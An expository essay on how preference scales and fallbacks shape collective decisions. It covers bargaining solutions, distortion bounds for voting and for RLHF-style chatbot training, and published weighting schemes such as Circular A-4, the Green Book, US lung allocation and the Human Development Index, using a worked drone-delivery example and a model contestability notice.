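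Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the fallback the status quo. But when an AI developer calculates a Nash product from survey answers, there are no talks that could fail, so the developer has to choose a fallback. The chatbot's current policy is one candidate, but the developer wrote that policy too. Similarly, if a safety specification limits harm "compared with doing nothing", someone has to define what doing nothing means.

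A developer can also choose a fallback by accident. Multiplying the scores on the city's form treats a score of 0 as the fallback. If the night residents wrote 20 and 10 instead of 10 and 0, their preferences would be the same, but the best p would fall from 3/4 to 1/8. So although the Nash product needs no common unit, it still needs a meaningful zero for each person.

Maximizing the product also involves a comparison between people. It is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so a 1 per cent increase in anyone's gain counts equally. With D as the fallback, the solution gives each night resident a gain of 3.75 and each service resident a gain of 3.125. At that point, a night point counts for 3.125/3.75, or 0.83, of a service point. This rate equals the tipping point because at any other rate the city could increase the product by changing the odds.

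The city may not be able to use a lottery or imitate one by banning flights on some nights. In that case, if D is the fallback, A gives the service residents no gain and B gives the night residents none, so the product of everyone's gains is zero for both options. If the fallback is instead each person's worst option, A's product is positive but B's is still zero, because one person with no gain makes the whole product zero. A would then win even against five thousand service residents.

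The product also depends on who counts as a party. If each group sends one representative and D is the fallback, the product becomes 10p × 5(1 − p), and the p that maximizes it rises from 3/8 to 1/2.

### Equal shares of the possible gain

Adding an option that nobody ends up choosing does not change Nash's solution, provided the fallback stays the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up this property in a 1975 paper, reprinted in *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*. Their solution starts from the largest gain each person could get over her fallback without pushing anyone else below their own fallback. It gives everyone the same fraction of that gain, and makes the fraction as large as possible.

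With D as the fallback, a night resident gets a fraction p of her possible gain and a service resident gets 1 − p, which are equal at p = 1/2. With each person's worst option as the fallback, the fractions are p and 1 − p/2, which are equal at p = 2/3. These last two fractions are the range-normalized scores. With that fallback, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution therefore uses range normalization again, but it maximizes the lowest score instead of the sum.

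Using each person's worst option as the fallback also makes the result sensitive to new options again. If the list includes the evening ban, which the night residents score at 11 and the service residents at 0, the chance of A rises from 0.67 to 0.71, even though the city doesn't adopt the ban. Under Nash's solution, the chance stays at 3/4.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, proved that, under axioms he considers plausible, bargainers must be comparing their utilities with each other's. If he is right, a bargaining rule that avoids these comparisons leaves out something people do when they bargain.

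### How much a ranking rule can lose

Rankings lose information, and *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced distortion to measure how much harm this can do. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the total achieved by a rule that uses only rankings.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose 50 of 100 people prefer option a and the other 50 prefer b. The rule has to break the tie, and it picks a. The first 50 might be almost indifferent and value both options at about 0.5, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. Option a then has a total value of 25 and b has 75, so the rule achieves only a third of the possible total.

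These ratios have a limit only if people's utilities are restricted. Most of this research uses the unit-sum assumption, under which each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. Take plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins. With four options, the winner is the favourite of at least a quarter of the voters. Each of them values it at 1/4 or more, because a person's favourite is worth at least the average of her four utilities. The winner's total is therefore at least a sixteenth of the number of voters. No option's total can exceed the number of voters, so the distortion is at most 16. With m options, it is at most m², and Anshelevich and colleagues report that no ranking rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion of lower order than m².

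Without the unit-sum assumption, the voters who put the winner first might value it at almost nothing, and the proof fails. Even with the assumption, there is no limit to how many times higher the best option's total utility can be than that of the Borda winner. Suppose three voters have different favourites and all put a fourth option second. The fourth option gets 6 points and wins, since no other option can get more than 5. If each voter's utility is 1 for her favourite and 0 for everything else, the winner's total utility is 0, while each of the other options has a total of 1.

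Evaluating ranking rules with this measure therefore requires the common scale that the rules themselves avoid. In the drone example, majority voting picks B. With D off the list, range normalization gives A a total of 5.5 and B a total of 5, so majority voting falls about 9 per cent short of the best total. Sen's scale, which satisfies the unit-sum assumption, gives B the higher total, so majority voting achieves the best total. The residents' ballots and preferences are the same in both cases. With no normalization, the ratio of A's total to B's is (30r + 25)/50, which grows without limit as r increases.

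Researchers in this field are open about assuming normalized utilities. Aziz writes that many distortion bounds "hinge on" this assumption, and that it can be seen as a "trick of the trade" for obtaining reasonable guarantees. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) points out that assuming unit-sum utilities is equivalent to leaving utilities unrestricted and judging options by normalized welfare. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that, for range-normalized utilities, the worst case always occurs when everyone scores each option 0 or 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) still adopts the unit-sum assumption, "following the literature".

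Aziz also shows that part of the guarantee holds without comparing utilities between people. Suppose an outcome achieves at least half of the highest possible normalized total. Then no other outcome can more than double everyone's utility, because it would also more than double the total. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change this. But it does not settle the drone decision, because moving between A and B in either direction makes somebody worse off.

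Another branch of the research, instead of normalizing utilities, places people and options in a space, for example of political opinions, and measures how bad an option is for a person by her distance from it. Anshelevich and colleagues report that some ranking rules then have a distortion of at most 3, however many options there are. Distance serves as the common scale, since a kilometre is the same length for everyone. The approach makes sense if the city is placing a landing pad and residents care only about how far away it is, but it would count a light sleeper and a heavy sleeper who live next door to each other the same.

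### Distortion in chatbot training

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply this analysis to language models. They want to know how much average utility developers lose by training on people's choices between pairs of answers. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that someone who values answer x at u(x) and answer y at u(y) chooses x with probability

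1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where β is the same for everybody. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At β = 5, someone with the largest possible gap between two answers picks her favourite more than 99 per cent of the time.

Random errors help here because they carry information about how strong people's preferences are. People mistakenly pick the answer they like less more often when their preference is weak. In the drone example, with scores divided by ten, A gets more than half of the choices between A and B if β is below about 1.9. Above that, B wins, as it does in a majority vote. At β = 2, a night resident picks A about 88 per cent of the time and a service resident picks B only about 73 per cent of the time, but there are slightly too few night residents for A to win.

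Some loss is still unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that values one answer at 1 and the others at 0, and a large majority that slightly prefers the others. They balance the groups so that every answer wins half of its comparisons, which makes it impossible to tell from the choices which answer the minority cares about. They prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

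(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, this bound is about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, achieves the bound exactly. RLHF, which picks the Borda winner if nothing limits how far training can change the model, has a distortion of at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4.

Developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that under such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this exponential growth to a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model tends to give (*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, 2026). They find that without a mismatch, RLHF with a cap on rewards achieves the best possible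 distortion up to a constant factor.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that deterministic rules using pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision have a distortion of at least about 5β/8. Nash learning can get close to β/2 for large β because it can return a mixture of answers.

Gölz and colleagues say that limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 is a weaker assumption than unit-sum or range normalization, since it doesn't require anyone to use the whole scale. This is true, but their analysis still treats a gap of 0.2 as equally large for everyone. Using the same β for everyone also assumes this, because doubling a person's β has exactly the same effect on her choices as doubling her utilities. In the drone comparison, A wins if β is 1 for everybody, but B would win if the night residents answered a little more erratically, with a β of 0.8. The choices alone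 can't show whether these residents care less or just pay less attention to the questions.

Developers can sometimes avoid choosing one answer for everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a model that may give different groups of users different answers. They extend the bound found by Gölz and colleagues to every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the model can give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues keep the limits of 0 and 1 and the shared β, and average utilities within each group, so the members of a group still need a common scale. The city has less room to personalize, because even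 if it stopped deliveries to the three night residents, they would still hear the drones flying to their neighbours.

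## What happened when public bodies published their scales

If the city printed its exchange rate on the form, residents could at least argue with it. Some public bodies have published similar figures for how much one person's dollar counts against another's, how many points a patient gets for her blood type, or how much income is equivalent to a year of life. Critics have attacked all of these figures, and some have changed, though not always because of the criticism.

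### Willingness to pay

Governments often judge a regulation by cost-benefit analysis, which adds up people's gains and losses in money. Analysts measure a gain by willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for it. This makes the dollar the common unit, but giving up a dollar is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. If two people want quiet nights equally badly, the richer one will usually offer more, so her preference counts for more in the total.

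Suppose the five service residents earn the median income and would each pay $10 for one point on the original scale, while the three night residents earn half as much. The elasticity of marginal utility, ε, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. Doubling someone's income divides the value of her next dollar by 2^ε. If ε is 1.4, a dollar is worth 2.64 times as much to a night resident as to a service resident, so she would pay only $3.79 for a point even if her preference is just as strong. The night ban is then worth $114 to the night residents and costs the service residents $250. Using willingness to pay therefore gives an exchange rate of 0.38, and B wins.

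Distributional weights correct for income by multiplying each person's dollars by

w = (y / m)^(−ε)

where y is her income and m is a reference income, such as the national median. With ε at 1.4, a person on half the reference income counts 2.64 times, and a person on double counts 0.38 times. The night residents' $114 becomes $300, and A wins by 300 to 250.

The weights restore the original exchange rate of 1 only because the example assumes the right ε and the same curve for everybody. A real analyst sees the $114 and the $250 and has to choose ε. At an ε of 1.0, the night residents' dollars count double, for a total of about $227, and B wins. The winner changes at an ε of about 1.14.

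### Circular A-4 and the Green Book

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, issues Circular A-4 to tell agencies how to do this analysis. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 2003 version with a draft revision that OMB published in April 2023. The draft let agencies weight costs and benefits by income.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, supported this change. Equitable Growth (2023) illustrated what the old method missed with a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The government's analysis listed billions of dollars in benefit cuts only as a "transfer" from the recipients to the government. Without weights, a dollar taken from a poor household and a dollar saved by taxpayers cancel out. With an ε of 1.4, a dollar lost by someone on half the median income counts as much as about $2.64 gained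 by people on the median.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the weights are factual. The Economic Policy Institute treated them as factual when it called ignoring the declining value of income "a clear empirical flaw". *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* takes the opposite view, objecting that the weights assume everyone has the same utility function and impose a considerable penalty on people with higher incomes.

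Richer people pay more to reduce their risk of dying, and OMB assumed that this exactly offsets their lower weights, so that every life counts equally. The article also objects to this assumption, arguing that the evidence does not support a complete offset. Suppose that doubling a person's income raises what she would pay for safety by only half. Someone on twice the median income has a weight of 0.38, so her life would count for 1.5 × 0.38, or about 57 per cent, as much as the life of someone on the median income.

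According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB kept the weights in the final version after the public comment period but raised the default discount rate from 1.7 to 2 per cent, which reduces the value of future benefits. The final circular of November 2023 gave the formula for the weights in footnote 126.

The weights lasted about fifteen months. An executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) on 6 February 2025 required OMB's director to revoke the new circular and reinstate the one from 2003. The order mainly required agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. Its subsection on the circular, printed in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), does not mention the weights or give any reason for removing them. Revoking the circular in effect changed ε from 1.4 to 0, an elasticity that gives everyone a weight of 1. President Trump had already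 ordered the weights' removal when *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) set out the modelling and data problems that agencies would face in using them.

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes its rules for appraising public projects in the Green Book. The 2022 edition allowed distributional weights with an elasticity of 1.3, so a pound to someone on half the median income counts 2.46 times as much as a pound to someone on the median. The government also uses this kind of elasticity to discount benefits to future people, who will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* assumes 1.0 for discounting, after listing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. In the drone example, an elasticity of 1.3 leads to A and 1.0 leads to B.

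A 2025 review of the Green Book found that several stakeholders were concerned about its approach to discounting. In response, HM Treasury (2025) commissioned an independent review of the discount rate and published the review's conclusions on 30 June 2026.

### How American hospitals rank patients for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs organ allocation in the United States. Since 9 March 2023, it has ranked patients for each donated lung by a published composite score out of 100. The score combines facts about a patient, such as how long she is likely to survive without a transplant and how far she is from the donor. Someone had to decide how much each fact counts, although the score doesn't add up patients' preferences.

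The OPTN's lung committee began with a public exercise in 2020, described in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020). The 196 participants compared six factors in pairs, rating how much more important one was than the other from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). They spent eight minutes on average. About 44 per cent worked in transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients. Because hospital professionals outnumbered the other groups, Alcorn also calculated a version of the results that gave six groups equal weight. The committee made its own comparisons too, and prepared for its second attempt with a discussion listed on the agenda as "Exchange Rates" (OPTN, 2020).

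| Factor | Public exercise, 2020 (groups equal) | Committee exercise, 2020 | Score at launch, 2023 | Score since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival while waiting | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donor | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

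Placement efficiency mostly means being close to the donor hospital. The committee treated the exercises as advice and tested several sets of weights by simulation (OPTN, 2021), so the weights at launch match neither exercise. Some participants had complained that one year was too short to judge survival after a transplant, and the score at launch used five years.

The project also ran into a problem that affects range normalization. Consultants estimated how much weight the old allocation rules had given to each factor, and found that distance accounted for 81 per cent. Alcorn explains that they had compared a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. When they used less extreme distances, distance's share was far lower, though still larger than any other factor's.

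### The blood-type scale

To turn a medical fact into points, the OPTN first converts it into a rating between 0 and 1 and then multiplies the rating by the factor's weight. Blood type has a weight of 5. Type O patients can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors, while AB patients can receive lungs from anyone. If x is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for a patient, the original rating was

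(100^x − 1) / 99

The published table of weights gave blood type 5 points, but no patient could get more than 0.455 for it. That maximum went to type O patients, for whom x is 0.5002 and the rating is 0.091. Type B patients got 0.244 points, type A 0.046 and AB none.

The committee had chosen a steep curve to favour the patients who are hardest to match. It used the same curve for blood type, height and antibodies. Antibodies can rule out almost every donor, but blood type never rules out much more than half, so type O patients stayed on the flat part of the curve. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, writes that the committee considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because a 2021 simulation predicted that type O patients would get more transplants anyway.

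The committee had planned to monitor transplants by blood type, and in July 2023 it received a report on the first three months. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type had risen. Type O patients' share of transplants had dropped from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. Doctors also reported growing queues of type O patients. Statisticians then checked the simulation and found that it had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood, so some of the predicted transplants could not have happened.

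The committee's leaders compared eleven new rating scales and adopted one that first divides x by 0.5002, so that type O scores 1 and AB scores 0. This is range normalization applied to blood types instead of people. The scale then applies a gentler curve, which gives 5 points to type O, 2.24 to B and 0.30 to A. Raising the weight for blood type was another option, but changing the rating scale generally helped type O patients more without raising deaths on the waiting list overall.

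The public had two weeks to comment, from 24 August to 7 September 2023, instead of the usual 45 days or more. Support averaged 4.7 out of 5, according to meeting minutes (OPTN, 2023). The main worry was that type O would now get too many points. One committee member called this comment subjective and replied that the modelling favoured the new scale. The committee approved the new scale by 12 votes to 0, and it took effect on 27 September, eleven weeks after the monitoring report (UNOS, *Implementation notice*, 2023).

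Over the next three months, type O patients received 11.6 per cent more lung-alone transplants, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale*. The median distance between donor and transplant hospitals rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles. In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden (2025) estimated that type O patients gained about 58 transplants and had about 5 fewer deaths.

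### Five points for distance

In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, linked the score to a rise in the number of lungs going to patients out of order. On 20 November, the OPTN's board voted to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight in proportion, according to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The maximum for placement efficiency rose from 0.4 to 0.64 of the maximum for survival while waiting. The most a type O patient can get for her blood type fell from 5 points to 4.72.

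The board used an emergency procedure, which let it invite comments after the vote. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. Before the score existed, the American Society of Transplantation (2021) had asked whether changes to its weights would have to go through public comment.

This time, many patients objected. The lung committee had voted unanimously against the change, according to *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), a Lung Transplant Foundation campaign page with a template letter. The foundation reported that, shortly before the 3 July deadline, nearly 350 people had commented through its website. Many sent the same letter, which asked the board to restore the five points.

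In another comment, a network for people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare disease that can destroy the lungs, wrote that its members often need platelet transfusions. The transfusions cause antibodies that rule out many donors, so the cut to antibody points hurts patients because of earlier treatment they could not avoid. The director of a laboratory that tests donor compatibility wrote that out-of-order allocation seemed to have fallen significantly before the board approved the change. RT Magazine reported a modelling study in which type O patients lost more priority under policies that emphasize distance. When the comment period closed, the new weights were still in force.

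### A year of life in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. It applies range normalization to these dimensions instead of to people. For each dimension, the UNDP sets a minimum that scores 0 and a maximum that scores 1. It uses the logarithm of income. Until 2010 it averaged the three scores. Since then it has multiplied them and taken the cube root, so that a high score in one dimension cannot fully make up for a low score in another.

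The economist Martin Ravallion objected to what the new formula implied about the value of life. Any formula of this kind sets a rate at which income can replace life expectancy without changing a country's score. Under the old formula, an extra year of life was worth about 10 per cent of income in every country below the income cap. Under the new one, it was worth

Y × ln(Y / Y_min) / (L − 20)

where Y is income per person, Y_min is the minimum income and L is life expectancy. In 2010 Zimbabwe had an income of about $176 and a life expectancy of 47, and the minimum was $163, which was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008. A year of life there was therefore worth about 50 cents a year, compared with almost $9,000 in the richest countries. A poor country's score could rise with slight economic growth even while its people were dying younger.

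Because the index multiplies its dimensions, it is very sensitive to whichever one is closest to its minimum, and Zimbabwe's income was almost at the minimum. The lowest income on record therefore set the value of a year of life, much as rule E changed the value of a night point in the drone example. Later editions kept the multiplication but lowered the minimum to $100, which would raise Zimbabwe's figure to about $3.70.

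### Who moved the numbers

Experts raised most of the objections to the scales themselves. Economists and policy institutes argued over ε, an economist calculated the 50 cents, and doctors and statisticians found the fault in the blood-type scale on behalf of patients. The exception is the 2026 lung dispute, in which patients themselves objected, though many relied on a letter that an advocacy group had written for them. The change they opposed was also unusually easy to understand, because it visibly moved five points from medical factors to distance.

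Published formulas did not always show people the exchange rate. Anyone could look up the weight of 5 for blood type, but they had to check a second table to find that type O patients got only 0.455 points. The UNDP printed its formula, but the price of a year of life appeared only after Ravallion calculated it. A body that publishes only its weights can therefore leave out the number that decides the outcome.

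The blood-type case is the only one in which evidence against a scale clearly led to a new number. The committee had said what the scale should achieve, arranged in advance to count the results, and had the authority to propose a correction. Critics did not have to change anyone's view about how much type O patients deserved, because the count showed that the scale was not achieving the committee's own aim. The argument over distance is harder to settle by counting results, because the board and the patients disagree about how much efficiency should count against medical need. Monitoring could still show whether more people die waiting. The weights in Circular A-4 stayed in place despite the experts' objections and were removed after a change of government.

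## Stating the scale so that people affected can contest it

People affected by a choice of scale can contest it if they can learn that somebody made the choice, see what it does to them, propose a different scale, and get an answer from someone who can change it. Publishing the scale's parameters is not enough. Patients could look up every weight in the American lung score, for example, and still not know how few points their blood type would earn them.

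Researchers differ over how much "contestability" should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand the reversal of a decision. Experts may help the person interpret that information. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) focuses more on what happens after the person complains. Its criteria are whether she can see how to challenge the decision, gets a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receives an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. The drone residents need both, since they have to know what to ask a review panel and the panel has to be willing to reconsider.

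*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes explanations, which are factual accounts of a decision, from justifications, which are normative ones, and holds that contestability lets people demand both. "A won because one night point counts for one service point" is an explanation, but a justification would have to give a reason why a night point should count for one service point.

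*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contestability from recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts that a decision was correct and wants to know how to get a different one, while someone contesting it thinks it was wrong. Both may use a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, the city could truthfully tell a service resident that B would have won if she and one neighbour had scored A at 0 instead of 5. This gives her recourse, but only through misreporting her preferences. To contest the decision, she needs a counterfactual about the scale, namely that B would have won if the city had used variance normalization.

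### What a formula leaves out

If the city publishes only the formula for range normalization, (u − worst) / (best − worst), a resident can't see from it that other scales exist, so she has no reason to think that anyone chose this one. She can work out that her score for A becomes 0.5, but the result also depends on the other seven residents' scores, so she can't tell how the scale affects her. She can suggest another formula, but she can't tell whether it would change anything, and the city hasn't named anyone who could act on her suggestion.

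The formula also leaves out the list of rules, which determines each person's best and worst options. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the source of a wrong decision sometimes lies outside a model's internal logic. A resident who studied only the formula could not learn that adding a fifth rule, with low night flights, would have made B win.

The same paper distinguishes two standards of evidence for a challenge. Evidence meets the triggering standard, and starts a review, if it shows a serious possibility of error. It meets the overturn standard if it is strong enough to reverse the decision. What counts as an error depends on whether the city meant the scale as a report, a fairness device or a convention. A doctor's letter could show that a report is wrong, but a fairness device or a convention contains no measurement to correct.

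The city could still use one trigger for all three aims by starting a review whenever another scale with a serious defence produces a different winner. Variance normalization meets that condition here. To overturn the decision, a resident would also have to show that the city's own reasons favour the other scale, or that those reasons are bad.

### A notice for the drone rule

The city could publish a one-page notice like this one, with dates and offices invented for the example.

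| Question | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| What did the council decide? | It chose rule A, which bans drone deliveries at night and sets a wide service area. Eight residents scored four rules. Three of them wanted the ban. The other five preferred rule B, which allows night flights. |
| Whose gain counts as equal to whose? | The council treated the step from worst rule to best rule as equally important for every resident. For three residents, this is the step from night flights to quiet nights. For the other five, it is the step from the least service on the list (C) to the most (B). Losing night flights costs each of the five half a step. |
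| How close was the result? | On this scale, one point for a night resident counts for 1 point for a service resident. A wins if it counts for more than 0.83, and B wins if it counts for less. |
| Would another method change the result? | Yes. Variance normalization, which gives everyone's scores the same spread, sets the rate at 0.71, and B wins. |
| Who wrote the list of rules? | The planning office wrote it in March, before anyone scored the rules. It left out a total ban on drones, and it left out low night flights with a narrow area. Adding only the low flights would have made B win. |
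| Why this scale? | The council wants every resident to have equal influence. It chose this scale in April, before opening the forms, because listing the same rule twice cannot change the result. The scale does not measure how much anyone needs sleep or deliveries. |
| How can I object? | Write to the review panel by 30 June. You can propose another scale, propose another rule or dispute these reasons. The panel took no part in the decision and can change it. It will reply with its reasons within 30 days. |

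The second answer states the exchange rate in words that a resident can dispute without algebra. A service resident may reply that a quiet night and an extra delivery are not equal steps, or that the council should not have used C, a rule nobody would adopt, to measure her step. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* notes that people can contest decisions without fully understanding how they were made. But they need to know what they are disputing, and a sentence about sleep and deliveries makes that clearer than a rate of 1.

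People who know the reason for the scale can also see which arguments can succeed. Since the council never tried to measure need, the patient who needs urgent medicine would do better to ask for a separate limit on harm than to prove how much she needs it. If the city set such a limit, the notice should include that too, because it could override any exchange rate.

### How a notice can mislead

The notice gives the current rate, the tipping point and one rival rate. Listing every rate that someone has defended would be more complete, but residents would have to sort through the list to learn that the result depends on which rate is used. A shorter list lets the author choose which rates to include. For example, an official could list range normalization and the mean-to-minimum and maximum-to-mean scales, which all set the rate at 1, and call the ban robust, even though standard deviation,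 median deviation and mean difference all select B. To prevent this, the city could require every notice to include a serious rival rate from the other side of the tipping point, if one exists.

Whoever writes the notice can also choose groups that suit them. The notice groups residents by what they want, which makes the conflict visible. Suppose the council reports by district instead. One district has one night resident and one service resident, and two other districts each have one night resident and two service residents. In original points, the first district gains 10 − 5 = 5 from the ban, and each of the others gains 10 − 10 = 0. The council could then announce that no district loses from the ban, even though five of the eight residents do.

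Giving each resident an individual account would make this harder. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process for funding local projects that ends by giving each participant a receipt showing how the voting rule spent her share of a virtual budget. A similar receipt for the drone ban could show a service resident that she lost half of her step from worst to best, and that each night resident gained a full step. The receipt would not depend on how the council had divided the city, though in a group of eight it might reveal her neighbours' scores.

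An accurate, clear notice can still have no effect if nobody has to answer objections. Residents would know that somebody chose the scale and how it affected them, but they could not get it changed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of how public-sector AI rules connect explanation and challenge, interviewees distinguished courts from other channels such as mediation and ombudspersons. A resident is unlikely to sue over the scale, so these cheaper channels matter more here. They also need power over the scale, because an ombudsperson who can correct a mistyped score but cannot change the normalization would turn away most objections to this notice.

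Inviting comments is not enough either. The patients who wrote to the American transplant network in 2026 had a comment form, but the board had already voted. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part in repeated consultations without tangible outcomes. The city would do better to publish how many objections it receives and what, if anything, it changed because of them.

### Can laypeople judge these rules?

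The notice relies on people without mathematical training being able to form a view about how to combine preferences. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It compares adding utilities with the Nash product, which multiplies them. Participants imagined that the local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each with a different effect on three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the question, the proposals reduced waiting days, travel time or the cost of a medical visit, or added years of life.

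In one example, a proposal cuts the average cost of a visit by $1 for the first group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cuts it by $51 for all three groups. The first proposal ranks higher if the cuts are added, by 203 to 153, but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied, by 132,651 to 10,201.

Moore and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of 3,239 people who took a test on reading charts, the 646 who answered all 13 questions correctly could continue to the main survey. The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants who judged four scenarios apiece. One version gave only the numbers. The others added a bar chart whose areas showed the sums, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes showed the products, or both.

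| | Numbers only | With charts (range over the three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Nash product's proposal when the rules disagreed | 54% | 67–76% |
| Chose the sum's proposal when the rules disagreed | 17% | 11–18% |
| Chose the shared proposal when the rules agreed | 42% | 64–76% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent in every row. People preferred the Nash product in all four versions, including the one whose only chart represented the sum. They also preferred it to a sum that penalises inequality, wherever the two rules differed, and to choosing whatever is best for the worst-off group.

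The last row matters most for the notice. Participants who saw only numbers chose the proposal that both rules recommended just 42 per cent of the time, even though they had passed a demanding chart-reading test. A notice that gave only rates would probably confuse many residents. The city could add a line from 0 to 2 with 0.83 marked on it, B to the left of the mark and A to the right, and a dot for each method. Because of the test, the results describe only about a fifth of the people who applied, and a city cannot exclude residents who misread a chart.

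The results do not show that people want a Nash product in general. The phrase "best compromise" may suggest an even split more strongly than "best rule" would. Each scenario used one unit for all three groups, and participants could see what every group would get. A dollar off a medical visit counted the same whoever saved it, so participants did not have to decide how to make different people's scores comparable. Moore and colleagues also set the fallback at 1 for every group, a choice that people in a real city would have to argue about.

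GPT-4 performed best of the language models that were asked the same questions. It also preferred the Nash product when the rules disagreed. When the rules agreed, it did no better than chance on the main set of scenarios unless the prompt described the volume calculation. Newer models might do better, but this result is a reason not to substitute a model's judgement for the residents' own.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people design a rule that would affect them. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that matches surplus food with organisations that distribute it. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend a recipient for each donation, which meant weighing recipients' need against volunteers' driving distance. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built models of their own judgements by choosing between pairs of cases or assigning points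 to factors such as poverty and distance. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. Staff then saw each recipient's Borda score and the average rank that each stakeholder group's models gave it.

Of the 23 people who joined, 15 completed all the individual sessions over a year. Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It distributed them more evenly than the staff had, with a Gini index of 42 out of 100 compared with 68 for the staff, without reducing efficiency. The participants, none of whom had a background in programming, mostly approved of the Borda rule, and some called it democratic. But three found it hard to think of an alternative, and it is hard to contest a scale without an alternative in mind.

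One volunteer did object when she saw the different groups' models side by side. She noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, and she trusted the organisation less as a result. The comparison gave her something specific to dispute, as the notice's two rates do. The people who eat the donated food did not take part, so they had no such chance. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally did not know how the food reached them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them.

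Later work cites *WeBuildAI* more than it extends the project's voting step. *The Right to AI* treats the project as a sign that participation can align an algorithm with local values. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) studies AI systems assembled from parts that different people contribute, and suggests that a Borda vote like *WeBuildAI*'s could govern them. But the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally, and emphasise that they did not implement collective governance.

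Stating preferences in plain language may also help people correct a system. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to list reasons for choosing one option over another and to group them into named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. In two of the experiment's three versions, the system showed participants what it had inferred about them after each choice, in words ranging from "prefer to skip" to "love", and let them correct it.

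They tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the named dimensions, rather than the same number of random ones, improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For dilemmas, participants' corrections added a further 2.3 or 4.5 points, depending on the form they took. For films, letting people only accept or remove a statement did not improve the predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves. Residents might likewise approve of a notice that has not helped them understand anything. Asking them which rule would win if a night point counted for 0.75 would be a better check of their understanding.

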